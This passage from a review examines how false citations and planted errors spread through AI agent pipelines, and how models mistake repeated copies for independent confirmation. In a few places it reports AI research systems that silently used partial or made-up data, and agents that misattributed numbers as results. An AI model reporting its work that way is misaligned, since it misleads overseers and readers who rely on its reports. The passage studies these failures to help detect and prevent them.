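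Newer evidence makes this reply less convincing. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found 16 papers that gave the same wrong title for an article on a method called AugMix. They traced the mistake to its probable origin, the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website where the conference had published the article. Simkin and Roychowdhury's first formula would count 15 of those 16 citations as copies by people who had not read the article. But all the citing researchers may have read it on OpenReview and used the button. Each paper would then have taken the error directly from the same faulty record rather than from another paper, and the identical errors would not indicate whether anyone had read the article.

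The method is therefore better evidence of where references come from than of what people read. Other estimates of copying also vary widely. *Theory of citing* (2011), a review by the same two researchers, compares two older studies of references that contained someone else's mistake. One implied that 23% of authors had copied and the other 86%, though the second was based on seven papers. Copying is common now. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% admitted pasting in ready-made references without checking them.

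### References to papers that nobody wrote

Language models can produce references to papers that do not exist, by combining real researchers' names with a plausible title and a suitable journal. A misprinted reference, by contrast, still belongs to a real paper. Several research teams have searched published papers for invented references, using software to extract the references and look them up in databases, then checking doubtful ones by hand.

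Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million references from eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, did the same for three conferences on language technology. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education, including the SIGCSE Technical Symposium. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined 50 survey papers about language models. Other authors often reuse the reference lists of survey papers.

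| Study | Papers searched | Faulty references found | Evidence of copying between papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381, from 2020–2025 | In 1.61% of papers in 2025, against an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 | Yes, for some wrong titles |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842, from 2024 and 2025 | In 0.28% of papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025 | Yes, through online databases |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers | 30 references in 14 papers; at SIGCSE, 3 in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026 | None |
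| İlter | 50, from September 2025 to January 2026 | 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%), in four papers | None |

The rates are not directly comparable. İlter's 0.14% is a share of references. As a share of papers, his result would be 8%, though from a very small sample. Xu and colleagues also counted real papers with badly wrong titles, which made up 136 of their 739 cases, while the other 603 were references that nobody could trace. Since 0.76% to 0.98% of papers already had such faults in each year from 2020 to 2024, language models cannot have caused all of them. The jump in 2025 fits the spread of AI writing tools, but neither Xu's team nor Sakai's could establish how any particular reference originated.

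İlter's paper corrects his own earlier result. In January 2026 he had reported that 17% of the references in the same 50 surveys led nowhere. After a reader asked about the figures, he checked the authors' original files and found that his software had caused nearly all the failures. It had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text had damaged genuine identifiers. None of the 939 references it had flagged was invented. The software had also failed to extract any references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 invented references.

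Most of the fabricated references İlter confirmed were what he calls *chimeric* references, which combine the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue. Two carried the correct identifier of the real work, so a program that tested only whether the identifier worked would have accepted them. *Testing Our Foundations* gives a similar example, a real title and venue with entirely the wrong authors. Human reviewers are unlikely to catch such errors either. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

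An invented reference in a single paper gives a claim false support, but nobody has yet passed the error on. Sakai and colleagues found that some invented references do spread. Google Scholar, the academic search engine, had an entry for a nonexistent 2024 paper on attacking language models, and more than one paper had cited it. An author could have copied the false reference from there without using a language model. Sakai and colleagues also warn that AI research agents collect references from such databases automatically, so a single false entry could reach many papers.

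### Real numbers in the wrong place

AI agents can now run experiments and write papers about them, and their errors are often subtler than fabrication. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues studied papers from a test in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026). An AI judge had found that only 21 of the 135 papers met its standards of research integrity. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 11 of its 15 papers pass, while six agents had none pass.

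Human annotators took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and searched for each one in the agent's saved files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. An agent might, for example, have reported a setting from a configuration file as a result. These errors misreport a sound source within a single project, though commentators had tended to describe such failures as fabrication. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the files does little to catch them, because that check accepted between 87% and 95% of the misplaced numbers.

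These are also first errors, since the study did not track whether later work repeated the numbers. However, another agent that used one of the papers would get a precise figure from a real measurement, attached to the wrong claim. The annotators could detect the mismatch only because the benchmark had kept every file, and researchers rarely publish all their files with ordinary papers.

### Models that choose the same papers

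Even when every reference is real and accurate, AI systems may create an appearance of agreement by favouring the same works. For *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues gave eleven models from three companies the titles and abstracts of real papers on one machine learning topic. Each model wrote 120 short texts. For each text, it was shown 30 papers drawn at random from a pool of 120 and could cite at most ten. The researchers replaced the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts so that the models could not simply pick famous work.

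If the models had chosen at random, the twelve most-cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. They received between 23.3% and 30.2%, depending on the model, and the most-cited papers were largely the same across models. Eight human experts did part of the same task and gave 18.9% of their citations to the top twelve papers, close to the 18.7% expected by chance. One person did most of the experts' work, which weakens this comparison.

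The models had not seen one another's choices, so this is convergence and not propagation, as in Barnett's chicken example. A reader who found the same paper cited in reviews by several models might take the citations as independent judgments of its importance, when the models may share a preference. Using models from different companies helps only partly. The best mixture Alemohammad and colleagues could construct still showed 55% of the excess concentration.

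## How an error changes as it passes between AI agents

Singh and Pawar studied what happens to a wrong number after it first appears by planting false ones in their financial-report pipeline and following them to the final text.

### From a wrong cost to an approved report

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with a report on the aircraft maker Boeing. The researcher agent, the only one with access to the company's filings, passes on notes that put Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The analyst agent sees the notes but not the filings, and calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer agent, which sees only the analyst's text, describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer agent can check only whether the result is consistent, and approves it as "well-structured analysis with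 sound reasoning".

The original number was 12.8% too high. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before. If so, costs actually fell by about 4%, to the true figure of $63.1 billion, and the writer explained an increase that never happened. The example also gives no source for the supply chain disruptions.

Each new version of the claim is harder to check. Anyone with the filings can look up the cost in a minute. Checking the growth rate takes two years' figures and a calculation, and checking the explanation means finding out why Boeing's costs changed, which may not be in the filings. Laundering differs from simply repeating an error because the claim loses its checkable form.

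In this example, though, the loss is incomplete because the writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion figure. A reviewer with the filings could have caught the error at once. A shorter report that kept the growth rate and the explanation but left out the dollar amount would have been much harder to correct.

### How well checkers find the error at each stage

For the experiments, Singh and Pawar used 140 questions about real company filings, each with an expert's answer. Once the researcher agent had written its notes, a program altered two or three numbers per question, 346 in all. It shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. (The Boeing figure falls outside this range, so it is best read as an illustration.)

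Two checkers then examined the text at every stage. One was OpenAI's model gpt-4o, which had no sources and could judge only whether a claim seemed plausible. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

| Text examined | Errors found by gpt-4o without sources | Errors found by the program with the correct numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% |
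| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. The reviewer changed little, so the rates stayed almost the same at the last step.

In the final version, both checkers missed the same 82 errors (23.7%), which Singh and Pawar count as surviving undetected. Some of these errors may no longer have been in the text. In a later run of the pipeline on another model, without any checks, 39% of the planted numbers no longer appeared in the final report. No checker can find a number that an agent has left out, so the falling rates in the table probably combine disguised errors with deleted ones. Singh and Pawar also state that every planted error was detectable at the first stage, but the two checkers together found 97.7% there and missed eight.

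Stronger models find more errors without seeing the sources, but they still miss some. Among four other models that read the researcher's notes, Meta's Llama 3 found 51.4% of the errors and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 found 87.0%. All four caught more of the false percentages than of the false dollar amounts, probably because a profit margin that is ten points too high looks odd, while a cost that is a fifth too high may not. Singh and Pawar estimate that Qwen3.5 would find only 60–65% of the errors in the final report, but they did not test this. They describe the limit on finding errors without sources as structural. The wide gap between the models suggests that a good part of this limit depends on ability, although even a very able model cannot spot an entirely believable false number without looking it up.

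### Checks at every handoff

The third experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Google's gemini-2.5-flash. The first had no checks. In the second, a program compared the numbers with the correct ones after the reviewer finished. The third ran the same program at each of the three handoffs and passed its corrections to the next agent. Singh and Pawar call these checks gates.

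Without checks, 60.7% of the planted numbers were still in the final report, compared with 58.4% with the final check and 16.2% with the gates. The number of reports free of planted errors rose from 26 of 140 without checks to 28 with the final check and 96 with the gates.

Singh and Pawar conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". Their comparison does not establish this, because the final check ran after the last agent and could not correct anything. The difference of 2.3 points (eight errors) is therefore presumably chance variation between runs. A fairer comparison would have had the final check return a faulty report to the writer. That might have worked reasonably well, since in the first experiment the program with the correct numbers still found 67.1% of the errors in the final version. The gates clearly helped, but nobody has shown that a late check that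 could correct errors would fail.

The paper also offers a formula for how many errors get through. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the shares of errors that escape each gate, the share that escapes all three is

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106.

The measured survival was 16.2%, and Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that the gates failed to detect after agents rounded or reformatted them.

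A more basic problem is that multiplying the escape rates is correct only if each gate's rate is calculated from the errors that escaped the earlier gates. The published rates are shares of all 346 errors. If they were conditional rates, the three gates together would have caught 89.4% of the errors. They actually caught 76.9%, hardly more than the first gate alone (75.4%), because the later gates mostly flagged the same numbers again. So 23.1% of the errors escaped every gate, more than twice what the formula predicts. Only 16.2% survived, presumably because agents drop some numbers unprompted, as they did in the unchecked pipeline. The formula comes fairly close to that figure mostly by luck.

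The same confusion affects the paper's most striking figure. Most of the planted numbers had already disappeared before the third gate, which caught only 10.7% of the errors. Singh and Pawar nevertheless take the remaining 89.3% as evidence that an error is nearly irreversible once it is part of a narrative.

| Gate placed after | Planted numbers still in the text | Caught, as a share of all 346 | Caught, as a share of those still in the text |
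|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 44% |

The last column is a calculation from the published rates and assumes that every number a gate caught was still in the text. On that assumption, the third gate caught 44% of the errors it could have caught, still well below the other two gates. Prose may be harder to check, or the earlier gates may have removed the errors that were easiest to match. Only a run with a single gate after the writer could distinguish between these explanations.

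The middle row also casts doubt on the advice to invest in the first gate above all. That gate flagged three-quarters of the errors, yet 70.2% of the planted numbers were still in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2% when there were no checks. The gap widened one stage later, to 24.6% against 65.9%, after the second gate had repeated many of the warnings. The repetition may explain much of that difference, but no run used the first gate alone, which would have helped separate the two effects.

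The gates added about 0.9 seconds in total, and only one of their 266 interventions was a false alarm. But they had the correct numbers in advance, which a real company would have to retrieve from the filings. In 87 of the interventions, the false number disappeared but the correct one didn't replace it, leaving a gap in the report. The average quality score was 4.44 out of 5 with the final check and 3.93 with the gates. The rater, like the reviewer agent, had no sources and scored consistency, so it could rate a consistent report based on a false number above an accurate one with a gap.

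Survival is a narrow measure because it requires the planted number to appear in the report to within 2%. A Boeing report that dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise would apparently count as clean, so the true rate of laundered errors could be higher than 16.2%. The models tested are also well behind the best available in late 2026, and financial figures are unusually easy to check because each has one right value. A gate of this kind would have no reference value for a phrase like "supply chain disruptions".

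### Pipelines that are not a straight line

All of these results come from a chain of four agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested other layouts by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In two systems where a coordinator directs several workers, the notice reached every agent when it started with the coordinator. When it started with a worker, it reached 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other. Checking the coordinator's output would therefore protect many more agents than checking a single worker's output.

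*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a much larger figure, an "error amplification" of 17.2 times, for agents that work separately and have their answers combined at the end. This is an estimate, from logs of the agents' activity, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not a count of wrong answers. Groups of agents failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. On financial analysis, however, a coordinated group had a success rate of 63.1%, against 34.9% for a single agent, apparently because several agents could research different parts of a question at once.

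### When a handoff repairs an error

*Hallucination Cascade* reports more favourable results for chains. Its agents answered general questions on ten topics, including DNA and the Roman Empire, in chains of two or three. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. Agents corrected the error in 35.2% of the transitions between agents, weakened it in 19.4% and deleted the claim in 11.4%. The error stayed the same in 21.3% and grew worse in 7.3%.

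In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. The averages show that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs and Llama 3 always wrote third, so the fall in unsupported content might only reflect a more cautious last model. A further test varied the order of the models. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, but chains that ended with it scored 0.326 or 0.338. It made fewer unsupported claims when it had earlier answers to work from, so at least part of the improvement seems to come from the chain.

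A message from another agent can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model has the evidence to answer correctly. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this at a single handoff in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They gave five models the passages or database descriptions needed to answer a question, and compared each model's answers with and without a message from another agent. Of the 2,667 questions that the models could answer correctly from the evidence alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after reading the message. In the worst combination of model and task, the figure was 32%.

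In 77 of 82 cases that Gong and colleagues examined, the model had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer rather than making a random error. It often cited the right evidence in its reasoning but followed the sender anyway. Having the model answer before it saw the message did not prevent this. An agent with access to the evidence can repair an error, but it may still defer to another agent that is wrong.

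The messages also helped models that would have failed alone, so cutting them off would not solve the problem. On average, the help and the harm were about equal. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on the tasks tested.

A wrong message could still help the receiver if it included the sender's reasoning. One sending model, Kimi K2.6, wrote long explanations, and on 22 questions its wrong answer led the receiver to a better one. In 86% of these cases, the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning, so a receiver given only the conclusion would have missed it. Gong and colleagues also found that pointing out the exact location of an error improved answers the most. A general warning helped less, and a warning about the wrong place did not help at all. The most effective correction therefore requires a person or program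 to have already found the error.

Discussion among several agents does not reliably correct an error. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to some members of three-agent groups, none of which were instructed to deceive. When only one agent had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among three separate answers. On moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 percentage points under one voting rule, because the misled agent persuaded others that would have outvoted it. When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points. A one-sentence warning that the material might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points under voting.

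Copying a false claim accurately doesn't correct it, and accurate copying isn't automatic. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that repeated translation by language models distorted news articles, usually more so in longer chains. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment in which 15 agents had passed on a message with little change. The agents had been told to pass it on "as accurately as possible", and the accuracy vanished when the researchers removed that instruction.

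### Lost details and approval without evidence

A claim can also become stronger without anyone altering it, if agents leave out the facts that qualify it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the background to moral disputes and news stories into short factual statements, divided these among agents, and counted how many remained after three rounds of discussion. With the agents arranged in a chain, GPT-4.1 lost 64% of the important facts in the moral disputes and 73% in the news stories. Gemini 3 lost 23% and 37%, and Qwen 3.5 lost 22% and 29%, so the loss depends heavily on the model.

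Meanwhile the agents' opinions converged. Someone who read only the last round would see more agreement and fewer supporting facts than someone who read only the first. Readers of the Iraq assessments similarly saw growing confidence and fewer doubts. In a pipeline where each agent receives only the previous agent's text, the next agent could not recover the lost facts.

Adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily stop an error from spreading. The outdated notice eventually reached every agent in five of the six systems that Xie and colleagues tested, including some with agents assigned to review or quality control. The test was severe, because the notice was in the first agent's basic instructions, which agents are built to trust. Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. As evidence, they report that agents had produced 1.0 round of contaminated work before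 a correction at step 2 and 3.9 rounds before one at step 6. That count measures how much work would need redoing, but it would rise with any delay, even if late corrections succeeded just as often as early ones.

The Boeing reviewer's approval was not evidence for the cost under Goldman's test, because the reviewer would have approved any figure that agreed with the rest of the text. But it made the report look better supported, and a reader who did not know what the reviewer had seen could easily mistake the approval for a check against the accounts.

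Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. In some runs, the systems tested a method on only part of the data, or on data they had made up, and did not disclose this in the paper. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers identified flawed research with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. When it also had the activity logs and program code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

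## Whether AI agents notice that several sources are one

The reviewer agent in the Boeing pipeline could not have noticed a shared source, because it saw no sources. An agent that searches the web sees the pages and often their references, so it could discover that five pages all derive from one forum post. Bara's proof that reports alone cannot reveal their origins does not apply when the links between pages are visible. Jiao and colleagues tested whether language models use such links.

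### The Karneth bronze

The LaunderBench test set has 100 bundles of five web pages, each about an invented subject. Every page comes with its web address and a list of the other pages it cites. In a worked example, four pages give the melting point of "Karneth bronze" as 924 °C, and all four cite a blog by a hobbyist who melts scrap in a garage. The blogger never got a clean thermometer reading and calls the figure a hunch. GPT-4o-mini read the five pages and replied that the figure was well established and "routinely cited in foundry practice".

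Claude Opus wrote the pages, and a program arranged the citations into 34 chains, 33 stars and 33 cases of fake corroboration. GPT-5.5 had to report that it had no information about each subject.

For 96 of the claims, Jiao and colleagues made a second bundle in which at least two independent primary records support the same figure. For the bronze, these include a laboratory report and an entry in an alloy registry. Doubting every claim would give a model a perfect score on the weak bundles, and believing every claim would do the same on the well-supported ones, so a model has to tell the two kinds apart to do well on both.

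Twelve models answered each question and stated how well established the answer was. Seven of them presented between 29% and 96% of the weak claims as established, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) presented 0% to 5% of them that way. These five also accepted 79% to 100% of the well-supported claims, so general caution does not explain their low rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the fewest, 79%, partly because it was reacting to the artificial setting. In 13 of its 20 rejections, it objected to the placeholder web addresses, which end in ".example". When the prompt contained only the question, it accepted 94 of the 96 well-supported claims and still presented none of the weak claims as established.

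Among the six models that laundered most, 79% of the laundered answers cited agreement between several sources. The models failed most often on chains. GPT-4.1, for example, laundered 33 of the 34 chains, 22 of the 33 cases of fake corroboration and only 7 of the 33 stars. This is consistent with the root being harder to see in a chain than in a star, although the three patterns used different claims.

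The percentages depend heavily on which model wrote the pages. When o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote 30 new bundles, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 96% to 37% and 47%. But the five commercial models with high rates still laundered at least 5 of 30 in each new set, and the five with low rates laundered none. Opus and GPT-5.5 therefore probably did not score zero merely because they had helped make the original test.

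### When only the links differ

A weak bundle differs from its well-supported partner in more than its citations, because the author of its root often admits to guessing. A model could react to that admission without following any links, so Jiao and colleagues made 100 further pairs in which every page has the same neutral style and the roots are dated registry entries. Within a pair, only two citations change, so that the pages all lead back to a single registry entry in one version and to two in the other.

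| Model | Weak claims called established, first test | Well-supported claims accepted, first test | Called established with one root, link test | Called established with two roots, link test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
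| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Only GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their answers strongly when the links changed. Gemini, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, went from 18% to 99%. Haiku and Sonnet had looked almost as careful as Opus in the first test, but here they judged most claims with a single root to be established. Their earlier caution must have been mainly a response to the text of the root.

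A further version confirmed how much that text matters. When the roots were personal notes whose authors called the figure a guess, no model called more than 4 of 100 claims established, whether there was one note or two. The admission was unusually easy to find in this version because it was beside the figure on both root pages. In the first test, it appeared only once, on one of five pages, and some roots contained no admission.

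A model can be right to treat a claim with one root as established, since a single registry entry may be good enough for a melting point. A model that accepts both versions may have followed the links and decided that one entry was sufficient. The link test is therefore better at identifying models that use the links than at proving that the others ignore them. GPT-4o's 100% counts heavily against it mainly because it also accepted 72% of the claims in the first test, where the root was a guess or something equally weak.

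### Recognising a shared root and acting on it

Some models can identify a weak root when asked about it but still ignore it in an ordinary answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini each labelled all 100 weak bundles correctly when the prompt required a label for the type of source. In their earlier, ordinary answers, they had presented 29 and 32 of the same claims, respectively, as established. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports that experiments in *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) likewise found that models which recognise such cues do not necessarily use them.

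To find where the knowledge gets lost, Jiao and colleagues gave models progressively more help with 30 of the bundles. GPT-4o-mini laundered 22 of the 30 even with the full citation graph, which lists which page cites which. It laundered 6 when the roots were identified for it, 4 after writing its own diagnosis, and none when the prompt included the verdict on the sources. Including the verdict is close to an instruction, because the model need only repeat that the claim rests on one unverified source. GPT-4.1-mini needed less help and stopped laundering once it was instructed to trace the sources.

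Laying out the chain of reports explicitly can even increase errors. In another test, models read who had told whom about an event and had to say whether each person had heard the news from an eyewitness. GPT-4o made no mistakes when it had to work out the order from shuffled sentences, but it mistook 29 of 60 second-hand reports for first-hand ones when it received the chain as an ordered list.

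GPT-4o-mini also had trouble concluding that there was no good evidence. When asked to count the independent primary sources in each of 30 weak bundles, it correctly answered zero only three times. It counted the weak root itself in 14 bundles and one of the pages that repeated it in the other 13. But when a bundle contained one genuine record, it gave the right count in 25 of 30 cases.

Plain warnings worked much better. When a page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from one unsupported source, no model laundered more than 4% of the claims. That result depended partly on the prompt's instruction to be accurate about the strength of the evidence. Given only the question, GPT-4o-mini ignored the editor's note in 28 of 100 cases, up from 4 with the instruction. People who look up a melting point seldom ask how well established it is, so the 4% figure is probably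 optimistic for everyday use. Jiao and colleagues also tested whether a verdict stays intact when one agent passes it to another.

### Twenty real cases

The appendix to LaunderBench adds 20 documented incidents, including false claims about the toaster's inventor, the Brazilian aardvark, Dave Gorman's hitchhiking and Guttenberg's extra first name. When given pages that repeated the false claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 5 of the first 10 claims and 7 of the second 10 as established. Claude Opus presented none of the first 10 and one of the second 10 as established. After Jiao and colleagues added a page explaining where each claim had come from, GPT-4o-mini presented none of the first 10 and one of the second 10 as established, and Opus presented none from either group.

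For the second group, they also added the old Wikipedia revision where the claim first appeared without a source. GPT-4o-mini still accepted 7 of 10 and treated the revision as another source that agreed. A reader can detect the error from the revision only by comparing its date with those of the other pages.

Twenty hand-picked incidents cannot show how often agents make such mistakes on the open web. Opus also remembered from its training that some of the stories were false, an advantage it did not have with the invented bronze.

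### Repetition without links

Agents often receive passages with no information about who cited whom. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) studied this situation with GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages from web pages. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave models up to ten passages that contradicted their initial answer. In one condition the passages came from different documents, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document.

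The paraphrases changed more answers than the different documents did in all four models. DeepSeek-R1-8B reversed its answer in 76.5% of cases with paraphrases and 67.6% with different documents, and the figures for Llama 3.1 70B were 69.8% and 62.9%. Different documents were more persuasive when Llama saw only one or two texts, but the paraphrases overtook them as the number of texts grew. Repetition had less effect when the model had already seen evidence on both sides, and for Llama the different documents were again more persuasive.

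Naphade concludes that models give more weight to repetition than to independence. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because nobody checked whether the different documents had separate origins. They came from a search engine, and an AI judge had rated about three-quarters of the whole collection as weak evidence. It might be reasonable for a model to give more weight to ten versions of one good argument than to ten poor arguments. But the later paraphrases should have added almost nothing to the first, so their extra effect is harder to defend.

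It is also unreliable to ask a model what convinced it. Llama correctly identified the document that most influenced its answer for only 26% of the questions.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) avoided uneven quality by using false claims about invented people. The models read one news report or three and judged whether the claim was true.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
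|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from different outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

*Share of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true.*

Llama 3.2 and phi4 treated copies as confirmation, and the note changed their answers little. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording, and the note made it reject every claim, including true ones. If it had only discounted the copies, it should have accepted about 64% of claims, as it did after a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. The forced choice between true and false exaggerated the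 rejection, because when "unsure" was an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for every claim that came with the note.

Splitting a document into pieces can increase its influence on a model's answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, presented the same 160 words from one document as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points in four small open models. Software that retrieves documents for agents routinely splits them, so it could make one source look like several before the agent reads anything.

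### Five readers of one feed

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether several agents catch what one misses, using 1,090 rumours from six public events. The agents read feeds of social-media posts that were each true and together suggested a rumour without establishing it. In one feed about a siege at a Sydney café, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports about hostages, and an agent concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

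Hu and colleagues then combined the verdicts of five separate runs on each feed. Majority voting still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model given the original feed and the five agents' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

The five reports form a star because they all interpret the same posts, so their agreement adds little to the feed. But a vote would have failed even if the runs had made their mistakes independently, because voting corrects errors only when most voters are right. If each run has a 70% chance of accepting a false rumour, a majority of five independent runs will accept it about 84% of the time. The judge was also a weak safeguard because it was DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small model and one of the fourteen. A more capable judge might have made better use of the original posts.

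In a test on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, a monitor that warned agents when no single post directly supported a rumour raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the monitored agents could also answer "uncertain", which counted as correct for a rumour, and because an agent that rejected every claim would have scored 66%. The monitored agents did best on feeds with fictional names, where they scored between 68.3% and 76.8%.

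### Newer models and missing links

Jiao and colleagues collected their results in June and July 2026, and newer models have since replaced many of those they tested. Shao and colleagues tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a problem much like Enke and Zimmermann's. The models received three reports from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt specified exactly how dependent reports from the same source were. Three agreeing reports from one source provided as much evidence as one independent report if they were copies, about 1.3 or 1.7 at intermediate levels of dependence, and three if their errors were independent.

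Opus 5.5 gave the correct probability to within 0.001 in all but two of the 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. Both did far better than Enke and Zimmermann's subjects. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies the weight of about 2.9 reports, nearly the full double-counting error. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the starting probability in the prompt. But Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so the gap may reflect that setting as well as the models' ability.

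When the prompt described the dependence only in words, Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Requiring an exact match is harsh, because the words did not contain enough information to calculate the answer. Opus still came fairly close. For example, it gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 when the correct value was 1.70.

A blunt instruction to count each source once almost eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were copies. But it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports' errors were independent, because the models followed the instruction and discarded good evidence.

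These results show that the best recent models can account for shared sources in their calculations. The prompt disclosed the sharing, so the results do not show whether the models would discover it themselves. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds signs that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources, but concludes that combining evidence reliably requires information about where it came from.

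A working agent would have to look for that information. Jiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in gpt-researcher, a research program, connected to a simulated search engine. Neither model retrieved the root page in any of its 60 runs, although the reference lines in its material pointed to the page and it was available in half the runs. GPT-4o-mini laundered the claim every time. Haiku did so in only four runs, all when the root page was unavailable.

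Articles on the open web may not cite their sources. Metales and colleagues compared the text of a sample of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. This method found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had reworded. A second method, which compared names, figures and quotations, found 91% of the versions by one of those models, phi4, but only 17% of the pairs in which journalists at two outlets had written different articles from the same source.

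## Source labels that travel with a claim

It is easier to label a claim with its source while someone still knows it, and keep the label attached, than to recover the source later. American intelligence agencies have required such labels since 2007, and two research teams have now tried similar ones with AI agents.

### What American analysts must attach

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, issued two directives on written analysis in 2007, after the intelligence failure over Iraq. It reissued both in January 2015, according to FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, describes three main kinds of source label.

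The first is a numbered endnote, which analysts must add whenever they cite a source directly or a judgment depends on one. It should lead to the "most original source" that has the information in a usable form. The second is a source descriptor, a short account of what affects a source's credibility, such as its access, motives, possible bias and whether anyone has validated it. For intelligence reports, analysts must take the descriptor from the report and give a reason for any substantial change. The third is a statement summarizing all the sources. It should explain which sources matter most to the main judgments and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another.

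Of the three, only the summary statement directly addresses whether sources are independent. It is also the only one that ODNI "strongly encouraged" rather than required. Endnotes are a poor substitute because they identify documents, so 95 endnotes could cite 95 reports that all came from the same man.

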